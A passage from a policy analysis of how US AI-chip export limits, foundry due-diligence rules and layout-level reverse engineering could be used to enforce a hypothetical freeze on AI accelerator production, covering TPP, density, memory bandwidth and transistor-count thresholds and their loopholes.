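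Slower links between chips limited AI training less than the 2022 rule's drafters had hoped. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2023 that some chips outside the 2022 limits could offer nearly comparable ability to train AI models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later provided a public example when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s and described how its engineers had arranged the work to hide the delays between chips. By then, the October 2023 rule had dropped the link condition, which brought both the A800 and the H800 under control.

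Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 on an 814-square-millimetre die. That is close to the highest TPP an unrestricted data-centre chip can have on a single die. To stay unrestricted with a TPP of 2,400 or more, a chip has to keep its density under 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of modern silicon, nearly twice what a lithography machine can expose at once. Below 2,400, the density only has to stay under 3.2, so a chip just short of that TPP can fit on a die of 750 square millimetres.

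It reportedly uses the same die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity switched off. CSET notes in a footnote that a chip's TPP can change between the wafer factory and the packaging plant, because companies often cut performance during testing and packaging. A package with several dies has a higher TPP than any of the individual dies the foundry made for it. The rule also counts chips mounted on the same circuit board together, so that nobody can split a controlled chip into uncontrolled pieces and reassemble it.

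An exporter who ships finished products can manage these details. For a foundry, they mean that one set of masks can yield an H100 with a TPP of 15,800, an H800 that was legal to sell to China for several months, and an H20 that falls below every limit. The foundry's work is the same for all three. To enforce a freeze, it would have to judge a die by the fastest product that anyone could make from it, and so treat the H20 as an H100.

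Nvidia tuned its gaming cards the same way. After the 2023 rule put the RTX 4090 over the limit for sales to China, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, with some units disabled and a TPP of about 4,700. In the next generation, the RTX 5090 D kept the graphics cores of the RTX 5090 but ran AI arithmetic about 30% slower, for a TPP of 4,750. A freeze could use that precedent, which suggests that a company can limit a gaming card's AI speed without spoiling it for games. However, the silicon is still capable of full speed, so the regulator would be relying on Nvidia's lock.

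### Memory bandwidth as a third measure

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. Neither limit in the 2023 rule counts memory bandwidth, so fitting the fastest memory available didn't bring Nvidia's chip closer to either one.

For running a model, memory speed can matter more than computing speed. Take a language model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. To write one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read all the weights once. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so this takes 17.5 milliseconds and the chip can produce at most 57 tokens a second. The H100 needs 20.9 milliseconds, which limits it to 48 tokens a second. For training, or for serving many users together, the H100 is much faster. A rule aimed only at training could therefore allow the H20, but by 2025 AI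 companies were also spending heavily on running models, including models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia in a letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, without changing the published limits. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and commitments. The Financial Times reported that Intel gave its Chinese customers specific thresholds of 1,400 gigabytes a second to memory, 1,100 over other connections, or 1,700 for the two together. In July 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would grant H20 licences.

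The published rules already used memory bandwidth in one place. A separate paragraph of 3A090, as the Bureau of Industry and Security printed it in February 2025, controls HBM itself if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, but does not cover processors packaged with HBM. A limit on a processor's total memory bandwidth followed in January 2026. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the controls by moving some exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP under 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" under 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is a fast, stacked form of it. The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits. The H200 is an H100 with faster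 memory, at 4,800 gigabytes a second. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so the new limits are just above its figures, much as the original limits were just below the A100's.

The bureau's definition of total DRAM bandwidth covers memory inside the package, such as HBM, and memory outside it, such as the graphics memory on gaming cards. It leaves out memory that the chip reaches through its links to other devices, provided the exporter counts that traffic as "interconnect bandwidth". The exporter has to report the interconnect figure, but the two qualifying limits do not cap it. In principle, a designer could attach memory through a fast link so that its bandwidth counts toward the uncapped interconnect figure instead. An official reviewing each application would probably notice this, but a foundry that only checked the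 two limits would not. The definition also leaves out memory built into the logic die itself. The AI company Groq designed its first chip to work from such memory, with no DRAM beside it.

The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to confirm the chips' TPP, memory and interconnect bandwidths, and memory capacity before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory may test a representative sample of each batch. Such testing could help to enforce a freeze by catching a designer who had misdescribed a product, but it requires finished chips, so the foundry would already have made the first lot.

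Combining a TPP threshold of 1,600 with a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes a second, the figure in the reported Intel letter, would sort all nine chips in the table correctly. The older measures cannot do this. The combined test would block the four data-centre accelerators, including the H20, and pass the gaming card, the car computer, the laptop and phone processors, and the server processor at either clock speed. It would do less well outside the table, where it would pass Nvidia's L40S data-centre card, which reads its memory at only 864 gigabytes a second, and block the RTX 5090 gaming card, which reads at 1,792. The chips in the table were also not designed to evade this test.

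### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

Note 2 to the entry exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming and car chips, from both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800. At 4,800 or above, these chips are controlled but qualify for a licence exception. According to CSET, exporting an H100 to China in 2023 required a full licence, which officials would probably refuse, while an RTX 4090 needed only an expedited one. The RTX 4090 could go to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam without a licence.

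The Bureau of Industry and Security added the note so that the limits would not catch more and more ordinary chips as those chips improved. The precaution was sensible, because without it the Thor car computer would need a licence, and so would the RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card from 2023 with a TPP of about 1,860 and a density of 6.3. The bureau seems to have regarded the note as provisional, because it asked companies to suggest more precise criteria. Even the law firm Wilson Sonsini, in its advice to clients, mistakenly listed gaming chips with a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92 among those that need the exception, although Note 2 excludes them from the controls completely.

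According to CSET, officials and lawyers apply the clause by looking at whether the chip has physical features meant for data centres, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and at how the designer describes it in press releases and data sheets. Neither shows how a buyer will use the chip. Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software has forbidden most data-centre use since the end of 2017, yet in late 2023, according to press reports, workshops in China were taking RTX 4090 chips off gaming boards and remounting them on slimmer ones that fit into servers.

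The clause treats the RTX 4090 and the L40S differently, although they share a die. The L40S is a data-centre product with a TPP of about 5,860, so it needs a full licence. The exporter can tell the two products apart by their packaging, but the foundry cannot. Marketing material may not exist when the design reaches the foundry, and a designer who knew the rule would write that material with the rule in mind.

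The presumption of January 2025 treats an advanced logic chip as a controlled data-centre product, so American regulators do not ask foundries to judge whether it is one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foundry can overcome the presumption by relying on an approved designer's statement of the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and density or, in some cases, on a transistor count. A promise from the eventual user that the chip is for games is not enough.

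A clause about a chip's purpose would matter more under a freeze than it does now. Export officials can weigh the designer's account against the identity of the buyer, and refuse a suspicious sale of an otherwise legal chip. A freeze would remove that check, because it forbids the accelerator no matter who the buyer is. If the designer's description decided the matter, any accelerator with a TPP under 4,800 could be relabeled as a workstation card. It would be safer to use the physical half of the test, and check whether the die has circuits for fast links to other accelerators or for many stacks of HBM. A gaming card can do without these circuits.

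### What the limits would do in a freeze

A freeze that borrowed the export limits would stop production of the B200, H100 and A100, but not of chips for phones and most laptops. It would also let companies keep making data-centre chips like the H20, which Nvidia produced by reducing the performance of an existing chip for one market. If the limits applied worldwide, every AI chip designer would face them and have a strong reason to design for them from the start, using the silicon that the H20 wastes for something the formulas ignore, such as on-chip memory.

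Still, the density limit would accomplish more in a freeze than in export control. A foundry has a fixed supply of wafers, and density determines how much computing power each square millimetre provides. If unrestricted data-centre chips have to stay below 3.2, a wafer of them has at most about a sixth of the computing power of a wafer of H100s, and a seventh of that of a wafer of B200s. To make up the difference, designers would need six or seven times the factory capacity, and correspondingly more electricity and packaging. For training at least, the export limits would considerably slow the growth of computing power but not stop it, and buyers could still connect large numbers of the permitted chips. Gaming cards would be a larger loophole, since the exemption ignores density below a TPP of 4,800, and a wafer of RTX 4090 Ds has more than twice the computing power of a wafer of permitted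 data-centre chips.

TPP can also serve as a unit for totals. The January 2026 rule limits the total TPP of a chip exported to China to half the total supplied to American users of the same product. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A freeze that permitted some production could set its quota in TPP instead of number of chips, so that a factory couldn't produce more total performance by making each chip faster. Tracking that quota would require the finished product's performance figures.

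Governments that wanted a tighter freeze would have to lower the limits, and the figures above show fairly clearly the order in which this would catch ordinary products. Dropping the data-centre clause at the present thresholds would catch Thor and gaming cards from about the RTX 4070 upwards. A plain limit of 1,600, with no density test, would add the V100 and the larger server processors. A limit of 1,000 would add the best laptop chips of 2026, and a limit of 700 would add the 2024 laptop chip and just catch Google's first TPU. Tesla's 2019 car chip would be caught at 550, and phones by 250.

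Pressure to lower the limit could build quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in training needs. At that rate, to keep a fixed number of permitted chips from becoming more useful for training, a freeze that began with a TPP limit of 4,800 would have to cut it to 1,600 after one year, about 530 after two and about 180 after three. The 2024 iPhone processor, at 280, would become illegal to make before the end of the third year. This rough calculation extrapolates a single trend, and phones are poorly suited to training because their memory and connections are slow. That slowness is a reason to limit memory bandwidth and link speed as well as TPP, since a regulator could then tighten the rule on accelerators for longer before it reached phones.

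Ordinary chips are also getting faster. Apple's 2025 phone processor added matrix units to its graphics cores, and the peak TPP of Intel's thin-laptop chips rose by half between the 2024 and 2026 generations. Regulators expected to keep adjusting the export limits, but in response to better accelerators and new workarounds. CSET reported in 2023 that the Biden administration thought yearly updates would be necessary. An export agency can raise a limit when consumer products reach it, as long as China stays behind. A freeze doesn't allow this, because each increase would also permit faster AI chips.

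Designers could respond by limiting the AI units in consumer products, as Nvidia did with the RTX 5090 D. A laptop with a slower AI array would still work well, though features such as on-device translation and image editing would perform worse. Companies would have two or three years' notice to design around the limits. Combined limits on arithmetic, memory and links could therefore separate accelerators from nearly all ordinary chips for some years, if whoever applied them knew the chips' true figures. Foundries currently get these figures from their customers. According to CSET, foundries lacked the technology in 2023 to screen incoming design files for TPP and density.

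## Can a foundry recognise an AI accelerator from the design file?

A foundry could use the design file to check a customer's performance figures, because the factory makes the chip the file describes, whatever the customer has said about it. The foundry could probably recognise a large accelerator from the file alone, though it would need software that researchers have so far tried only on much smaller circuits. It would have more trouble telling whether a chip exceeds a numerical limit.

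### What the file contains and what it leaves out

Each shape in a GDSII design file has coordinates and a layer number, and the foundry's process design kit defines what each number stands for, such as transistor gates or the first level of metal wiring. A transistor exists wherever a gate shape crosses a strip of active silicon. The format does not mark any group of shapes as a multiplier or a cache.

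The format does record repetition. A designer can define a group of shapes once, as a cell, and then place it by reference thousands of times. The smallest cells hold a single logic gate. On a GPU, the largest may hold a whole processing block that engineers copy across the die. Cell names are often descriptive, but a designer can rename cells or break them up into loose shapes without changing the chip.

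Memory blocks are the easiest part to spot, because on-chip memory repeats one tiny cell, usually of six transistors, millions of times in a grid. A foundry can also recognise logic gates from its own library and blocks that it or its partners license to customers. TSMC's catalogue of such elements had around 93,000 entries by 2025. A licensed block that drives HBM or a fast link to other chips is a strong hint of what a chip is for. The multiplier arrays are more likely to be the designer's own work. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), a US trade group, told regulators that designers also routinely add "dummy" transistors, which do nothing in the circuit, so that etching and polishing proceed evenly.

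The design file does not include the chip's clock speed, the firmware (built-in software) with which a manufacturer can cap its performance, or a record of which units the manufacturer will switch off after testing. It also does not show what buyers will do with the chip. Some of these gaps matter less under a freeze than under export controls, because under a freeze a die's status would depend on the fastest product that could be made from it, and the layout shows what the silicon could do with every unit switched on.

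### The checks at tape-out

TSMC supplies its customers with technology files for three main checks. The design-rule check confirms that the factory can print the shapes. The layout-versus-schematic check finds every transistor, traces the wires between them, and compares the resulting circuit with the one the designer intended, so it catches a wire that ends in the wrong place. Resistance-capacitance extraction estimates how much each wire will slow a signal, which helps the designer predict whether the chip will reach its planned speed.

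None of these checks determines what the circuit computes. But the second produces a netlist, a list of the chip's components and connections, which reverse engineers use as the starting point for working out what a chip does. The third gives some of the data needed to estimate clock speed. A foundry would therefore start well ahead of an outsider who has only the finished chip and has to grind it down and photograph it layer by layer.

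### Estimating performance from a layout

Suppose a customer sends a foundry a 5-nanometre design of 500 square millimetres and calls it a workstation graphics chip. The numbers here are illustrative. Software first looks for repetition and finds 64 copies of one large block. Each block contains 2,048 identical circuits that multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total. The die therefore has 64 × 2,048 = 131,072 of these circuits.

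The analyst then has to assume a clock speed, and from the wire delays settles on 1.5 billion cycles a second. At two operations per unit per cycle, the chip performs 393 trillion operations a second. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 3,146, and dividing by the area gives a density of 6.3. That is just over the density limit of 5.92, so the chip falls in the upper tier of the US export limits. Small changes in the assumptions move it:

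| Change to the first estimate | TPP | Density | Place under the export limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,146 | 6.3 | upper tier |
| Clock of 1.3 billion cycles a second | 2,726 | 5.5 | lower tier |
| Clock of 0.7 billion | 1,468 | 2.9 | below both tiers |
| Clock of 2.3 billion | 4,823 | 9.6 | upper tier on TPP alone |
| Eight of the 64 blocks are spares | 2,753 | 5.5 | lower tier |
| The units multiply 16-bit numbers | 6,291 | 12.6 | upper tier on TPP alone |
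| Two dies in a package, clock of 1.3 billion | 5,452 | 5.5 | upper tier on TPP alone |

If the regulator accepts that the chip is not for data centres, the chip is exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Only three of the seven rows exceed that threshold.

The clock speed is the largest uncertainty. Timing software can narrow the range, but the speed also depends on the voltage and cooling the customer plans to use. Clock speed alone decides whether Intel's 64-core server processor falls inside or outside the export limits. Spare blocks also add uncertainty, and they are common because large dies usually have defects. According to Nvidia's published figures, the H100's die has 144 processing blocks, of which the fastest H100 uses 132. The package adds further doubt when another firm assembles it. SIA pointed out that, when the wafers ship, even the packaging company's statement about the final product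 is based on the intended design.

These errors matter much less for a chip far from the thresholds. Each block of the H100 has 2,048 units that multiply 16-bit numbers, so an analyst who counted all 144 blocks and guessed the right clock speed, 1.83 billion cycles a second, would get a TPP of about 17,300, compared with the true figure of about 15,800. The estimate would stay above 4,800 as long as the guessed clock speed was higher than about 0.51 billion. An analyst would have to overestimate the 2024 iPhone processor's TPP nearly sixfold to reach even 1,600. The method would easily separate flagship accelerators from phone processors, but it would be much less reliable for the gaming cards, car computers and server processors close to the thresholds.

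### Research on recovering a circuit's function

All this assumes that software can find the multipliers. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers from hardware reverse engineering, the field that deals with this problem. About half concern getting from a physical chip to a netlist, a step that a foundry could skip. Most of those that name a process node cover chips between 180 and 28 nanometres. Only four cover nodes of 22 nanometres or below, and none covers the newest transistor type, which TSMC uses at 2 nanometres. That lag would hamper an inspector who had only finished chips, but not a foundry with the design file.

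To work out what a netlist does, software first groups gates that seem to belong together, such as the similar circuits that handle each bit of a number. It then tries to identify each group by comparing it with a library of known circuits or looking for signs of arithmetic, such as the carry that an adder passes from each digit to the next. It can also work out which input wire carries which digit, because changing a low digit can alter more digits of the result than changing a high one. Finally, a solver can prove that the unknown circuit gives the same output as a known multiplier for every possible input.

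Fully understanding a chip would also require recovering the algorithm it carries out and working out its purpose, and Karadağ and colleagues found little research on either. Counting multipliers requires neither step. Most existing research is on grouping and identifying gates, which is what a foundry would need.

Many recent methods use graph neural networks, a type of machine learning suited to analysing connected things, such as the gates in a circuit. The program describes each gate by simple features, such as its type and number of inputs, then repeatedly blends in the descriptions of its neighbours. After two rounds, a gate's description reflects everything within two connections of it. The program learns from circuits for which researchers already know which module each gate came from. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) explains how to produce these circuits. The design software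 first keeps the modules separate and records which module each gate came from, then merges the modules.

One such system, GNN-RE, assigned more than 80% of gates to the right kind of sub-circuit, according to the survey *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022). The test circuits mixed multipliers, adders and control logic. Even for a legal test, a foundry would not need to classify every gate correctly. A multiplier has hundreds of gates, so a majority vote among their labels would still identify it if the errors were random. Repeated errors are more serious, because if the software misclassifies one unfamiliar multiplier, it will misclassify all 131,072 copies.

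Engineers can also build the same arithmetic in many ways. *ReVEAL* (2025), a paper on checking optimised multipliers, classifies them by the design used for each stage. *AppGNN* (2022) covers approximate circuits, which save power by tolerating small errors and have a different pattern of gates from an exact adder. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so accelerator designers have a legitimate reason to use unusual arithmetic. A designer who expected a review could also disguise a circuit.

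The published results may be better than a foundry would get in practice. Karadağ and colleagues criticise many papers for testing on netlists that contain only arithmetic or that design software has not yet optimised. Almost all the papers assume a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic for someone reconstructing the netlist from photographs of a chip but reasonable for a foundry. The reviewers could reproduce the key results of only seven papers, mostly because the others had not published all the necessary files.

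### From test circuits to 80 billion transistors

*RELIC-GNN* (2025) shows that researchers can analyse netlists of millions of gates, though for the narrower task of finding the registers that control a circuit's sequence of operations. A simple logic gate has four transistors, so if half of the H100's 80 billion transistors were used for memory, the rest could form up to 10 billion gates, over a thousand times as many as *RELIC-GNN* handles.

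Repetition reduces this gap considerably. The H100's 144 processing blocks are copies, so software would have to analyse only one, which can have at most about 560 million transistors, or 140 million gates. It would then confirm that the other 143 match by comparing shapes, without having to understand the circuit. It would also have to search the rest of the die for other arithmetic circuits. This is still much more than researchers have shown, but the network does not have to process a whole block at once. The system in *Wrong Code, Right Structure* trains on small samples of a large netlist to avoid processing it all at once.

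AI tools from 2026 have made identifying circuits easier. *RTLREX* (2026) describes a system in which a language model directs specialised programs to turn a netlist back into the kind of high-level code an engineer writes. It recovered exactly equivalent code for all 30 circuits in a 2022 contest on recognising arithmetic, more than the best earlier method. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) found that language models succeeded in 88 of 119 runs when software split the netlist into pieces and checked each answer formally, compared with 7 of 152 attempts when they had to explain a whole netlist in one go. With the whole-netlist method, larger models still failed on some small controllers, the circuits that decide what happens next, which are much less regular than an accelerator's multiplier array.

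Looking at pictures of a layout works less well. *THEIA* (2026) reports that general-purpose vision models did poorly at identifying and counting components in images of analogue circuits. A foundry does not need pictures, because its checking software already extracts every transistor.

A foundry with access to current AI and a few known accelerator layouts to practise on could probably build a usable tool for counting multipliers. None of these studies tried to estimate a commercial chip's performance, so the tool's error rate is unknown. The clock speed and the package would remain uncertain even with better AI, because they depend on decisions that are not in the design file.

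### Contracts and customers' secrets

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that judging a chip's performance from a design file "can be challenging", and that contracts might forbid a foundry to analyse the file for this purpose. Customers also had reason to lie. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) recounts that AI chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, also says that foundries had substantial difficulty detecting false statements about performance. The bureau decided to rely on the process node and the number of transistors, which it considered easier to verify.

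The bureau did not describe any trial of layout analysis. It needed a rule that foundries could apply almost at once, since it published the rule on 16 January and required compliance from 31 January. The industry had not offered a technical method either. When the bureau asked in 2023 how to help factories recognise controlled chips, SIA (2024) replied that a published list of companies would be more useful than warning signs, because its members already screened customers against such lists. A freeze that allowed a year for preparation could require more of foundries.

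Contracts are a weaker obstacle to a freeze than to a foundry acting on its own, because a government able to ban a class of chips could also pass a law that overrides them. But the commercial worry behind the contracts would remain. TSMC makes chips for competing companies, and it attributes their trust to a promise, made when it opened in 1987, never to compete with its customers. A detailed analysis of each design would create a new document that would be valuable to the customer's rivals. Customers might move to a foundry that did not do such analysis, unless the rule covered every foundry able to make their chips.

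### Disclosure, outside review and registered designs

A government could make the technical task much easier by requiring designers to submit the chip's high-level code with the layout, along with a statement of its arithmetic units, highest clock speed and planned package. The reviewer could then check the designer's claims instead of starting with billions of unlabelled gates. Software that chip designers already use can prove that the code and the netlist describe the same circuit, and the layout-versus-schematic check confirms that the layout matches the netlist. Matching a scanned chip to its description, which Baker and colleagues identify as an open problem, is harder because scanning introduces errors.

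The foundry would still have to rely on the designer's word for the clock speed and the package until someone tested finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has required independent laboratory tests for some exports since January 2026. A freeze could require similar tests for borderline designs. The foundry could make a small first lot for testing, but could not begin volume production until the results came in.

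Current rules require foundries to report much less than this. Under the January 2025 rule, foundries had to report each quarter on certain designers in Taiwan and other friendly countries. The reports gave product names and quantities but no information about the circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's first list of approved designers, whose statements foundries may rely on, had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet and the accelerator company Cerebras. Their compliance record makes it reasonable to rely on them to help keep chips from China, but under a freeze they would have more to gain from a false statement than almost anyone else.

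An independent reviewer could keep the analysis from competitors and foundry staff. The reviewer could work on an isolated computer system at the foundry and report only whether a design had passed. Confidential work with outsiders is already normal in the industry, and TSMC's partners include 13 suppliers of design software and seven cloud companies. But the reviewer would need tools that others had tested. Karadağ and colleagues note that government agencies often have to trust reverse-engineering contractors' claims because the tools and data are proprietary. Academic researchers lack a test set of layouts from known products, but a freeze authority could require chip companies to supply one.

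Registration would prevent a designer from getting one file approved and sending the foundry another. The authority would record a digital fingerprint of each approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single shape, and the foundry would make masks only from files with a registered fingerprint. Designers often revise a chip after testing the first samples, and each revision would need a new entry. Software can compare two layouts shape by shape, so the second review could cover only the parts that had changed. Registration would not correct a mistake in the first review, so the foundry would keep making an accelerator that had been wrongly approved.

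The number of designs is large but manageable. TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, using 305 manufacturing technologies. Reviewing them all within a year would mean about 50 every working day. If each took one engineer a week, the job would need about 280 people; if each took a month, it would need about 1,150. TSMC employs more than 90,000. These figures probably overstate the regular load, because many products stay in production for years and many use older nodes that a freeze would not cover. In the first year, though, reviewers would have to check the backlog of existing advanced products as well as new ones.

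A foundry could make prototypes without a full review and examine the design while the customer tests the samples. Several customers often share a wafer to try out their designs, and SIA puts the usual batch at a few hundred dies per design, too few for a large training run. Reviewing during testing would also reduce delays, which customers would probably mind more than the reviewers' salaries. A week's wait adds little to a design process that takes a year or longer, but a queue of several months could make a phone company miss its annual launch.

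## What can a foundry check without reading the design?

A foundry knows the process node and die size of every chip it makes without studying the circuits, because it runs the manufacturing process and prints the die. The packaging company can tell it how many dies the finished package will hold and whether HBM will sit beside them. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which considered design files hard to judge, based a rule for foundries on these facts and on who the customer is.

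### The 50-billion warning sign

The bureau made an earlier attempt in October 2023, when it gave foundries a list of warning signs. Number 19 was an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, or for a board or computer containing such a chip. The foundry then had to ask about the product's use, user and destination. If the answers left doubts, it had to ask the bureau for an opinion or apply for a licence. The threshold was just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, which has 54 billion transistors.

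The bureau later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the export limits. The H100 has a TPP of nearly 200 for every billion transistors. A chip with the same mix of circuits and 49 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 9,700, twice the 4,800 limit, but would not trigger the warning.

Packaging created a second gap. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have another company join two of them in one package. The foundry would see two unremarkable dies, and if it did not do the packaging, it might never learn that the package contained HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this as a way to evade the controls and said persistent efforts to evade them through intermediaries and shell companies were already under way.

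### A presumption and three ways out

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof for every logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging company that exports one must presume, even without a particular reason for suspicion, that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the upper tier of the export limits, and is meant for data centres. There are three ways to overcome this presumption.

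One thing a foundry can check is a data sheet or similar statement from a trusted designer, giving a TPP and performance density outside the upper tier. The bureau trusts two groups of designers. "Approved" designers are the 33 companies on its list. "Authorised" designers are unlisted companies headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that the United States treats as an export-control partner. They cannot have a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and they must let the foundry report on their orders.

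Authorised status was temporary. From 13 April 2026, a company would have kept it only by applying for a place on the approved list, and then for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. A company that applied on the last day would remain authorised until the end of June 2027. The bureau expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

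The other two ways out depend on a transistor count. Either the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and states that the finished package is below a limit, or an approved packaging company makes the same statement. The first list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung, Intel and TSMC. The limits are:

- 30 billion transistors for any chip, with or without HBM
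- 35 billion for chips without HBM that the company exports in 2027
- 40 billion for chips without HBM that it exports in 2029 or later

The rule does not mention 2028, so read literally, the limit for chips without HBM falls back to 30 billion transistors for that year. This is probably a drafting slip. Another paragraph should describe the chips that remain under the presumption, but it lists those below 30 billion transistors instead of those above. The Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted both passages unchanged in February 2025 when it corrected a different part of the entry.

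Chinese designers cannot join either trusted group, so the count was their only way to avoid a licence application. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025) relays a Chinese press report that TSMC told many of these designers it would stop shipping chips at 16 nanometres and below from 31 January unless an approved company packaged them. Wang reports in *TSMC tightens restrictions on Chinese IC firms* that TSMC also required a copy of the packaging company's certificate before shipping. Morrison Foerster explains that in November 2026 the bureau narrowed these options for some designers outside both trusted groups.

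### Counting transistors by area

The rule does not require anyone to count individual transistors. It defines an "approximated transistor count" for each die:

approximated count = transistors that the node can fit in a square millimetre × die area in square millimetres

The "aggregated approximated transistor count" is the sum of these figures for all the advanced logic dies in the final package. The sum excludes memory chips and logic dies that use planar transistors on older nodes. Because the limit applies to the sum, a designer cannot get under it by splitting one large chip into several small dies and packaging them together.

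A foundry can do this calculation once it knows a die's dimensions, without learning anything about the circuit. The result is usually too high, because real chips contain wiring, analogue circuits and gaps that hold fewer transistors than the node allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security regards this as a safety margin, because if the estimate is under the limit, the true count should be too. In borderline cases, the foundry may instead use its standard design-checking software to count the transistors in the design file, which is much easier than working out what they do.

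The table applies the rough method to eight dies or packages. TSMC does not publish exact densities, so the table uses outside estimates for its nodes. It also uses an outside estimate for the 14-nanometre node of Groq's chip, and Intel's own figure for the Xeon. "Passes" means the count would remove the presumption.

| Chip | Area (mm²) × density (millions per mm²) | Count (billions) | TPP | Result |
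|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A18 Pro, phone | 105 × 216 | 22.7 | 280 | passes |
| Intel Core Ultra 9 288V, laptop | 140 × 197 + 46 × 107 | 32.5 | 960 | fails until 2027 |
| Nvidia RTX 4070, gaming | 295 × 138 | 40.7 | 1,860 | fails |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, gaming | 609 × 138 | 84 | 5,290 | fails |
| Intel Xeon 8592+, server | 1,530 × 100 | 153 | 1,990 | fails |
| Nvidia H100, data centre | 814 × 138 | 112 | 15,800 | fails |
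| Nvidia V100, data centre, 2017 | 815 × 29 | 23.6 | 2,000 | passes |
| Groq's first chip, data centre | 725 × 33 | 23.9 | 6,000 | passes |

The phone processor passes, but by a smaller margin than under the TPP limits. Some analysts put the density of the same 3-nanometre node above 270 million transistors per square millimetre, which would raise the processor's estimated count to more than 28 billion. TSMC says its 2-nanometre node is about 15% denser still. On the higher estimate, a phone processor of the same size made at 2 nanometres would fail the rough count, and the foundry would have to count its transistors from the design file. That count would probably clear it, since Apple reported 19 billion transistors for its 2023 phone processor.

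Larger ordinary chips exceed the transistor limit even on an exact count. Apple says its M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100. The Chinese car maker NIO says its NX9031 driver-assistance chip has more than 50 billion. Server processors need many transistors for their cores and caches, which do little AI arithmetic. By the rough method, the 64-core Xeon has five times the limit, and even at half the density it would be far above every limit in the rule.

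Groq's chip is an error in the other direction. It is a data-centre AI accelerator with a TPP well over 4,800, but it passes on both the rough count and the company's own count of 26.8 billion transistors. The company's count is higher than the rough one because the chip consists largely of memory cells, which fit more transistors into a square millimetre than ordinary logic does. The rough count therefore does not always have the safety margin that the bureau describes. The V100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, also passes, despite its HBM. At 16 nanometres, a single die cannot fail the rough count, because the largest die that a lithography machine can print comes to about 25 billion transistors.

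The Bureau of Industry and Security considered it "very unlikely" that a package under the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That seems fair for the products on sale at the time, most of which were far larger, but less convincing for chips designed with the limit in mind. At 5 nanometres, the rough method allows a die of about 215 square millimetres. A die that size with the H100's mix of circuits would have a TPP of about 4,200 and the H100's performance density of 19.4, more than three times the upper tier's performance density limit.

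One advantage of the transistor count over TPP is that it stays the same when a chipmaker switches off units, as Nvidia reportedly does to make an H20 from an H100 die. A foundry using the count would therefore rate each die by the fastest product anyone could make from it, as a freeze would require.

### The industry's objections

Two months after the rule appeared, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) sent the bureau a list of proposed exemptions and corrections. Its members would have to do the paperwork, so they had an interest in reducing it. But they also knew how chips move between companies, and some of their objections would apply equally to a freeze.

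The association's broadest request was to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it said are unlikely to be useful for training AI. As a fallback, it offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a direct connection between dies. The 10 billion threshold is reasonable for chips like today's. A chip with that many transistors and the H100's mix of circuits would have a TPP of about 1,400 by the rough method, just below the lowest export limit of 1,600, or nearly 2,000 by an exact count. A designer who devoted more of the die to multipliers than Nvidia does could exceed either estimate. The fallback matters more under a freeze, because direct connections would let a designer build a large accelerator out of exempt dies.

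The association also asked for an exemption for shared prototype wafers. Under the rule, each customer's few hundred dies need the same paperwork as a production order. The association suggested accepting the foundry's own statement that a die has fewer than 30 billion transistors, because the die's transistor count is fixed by the time it ships. That argument doesn't cover the package, since a customer could still have several dies joined later. As a fallback, the association proposed an allowance of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer per production run.

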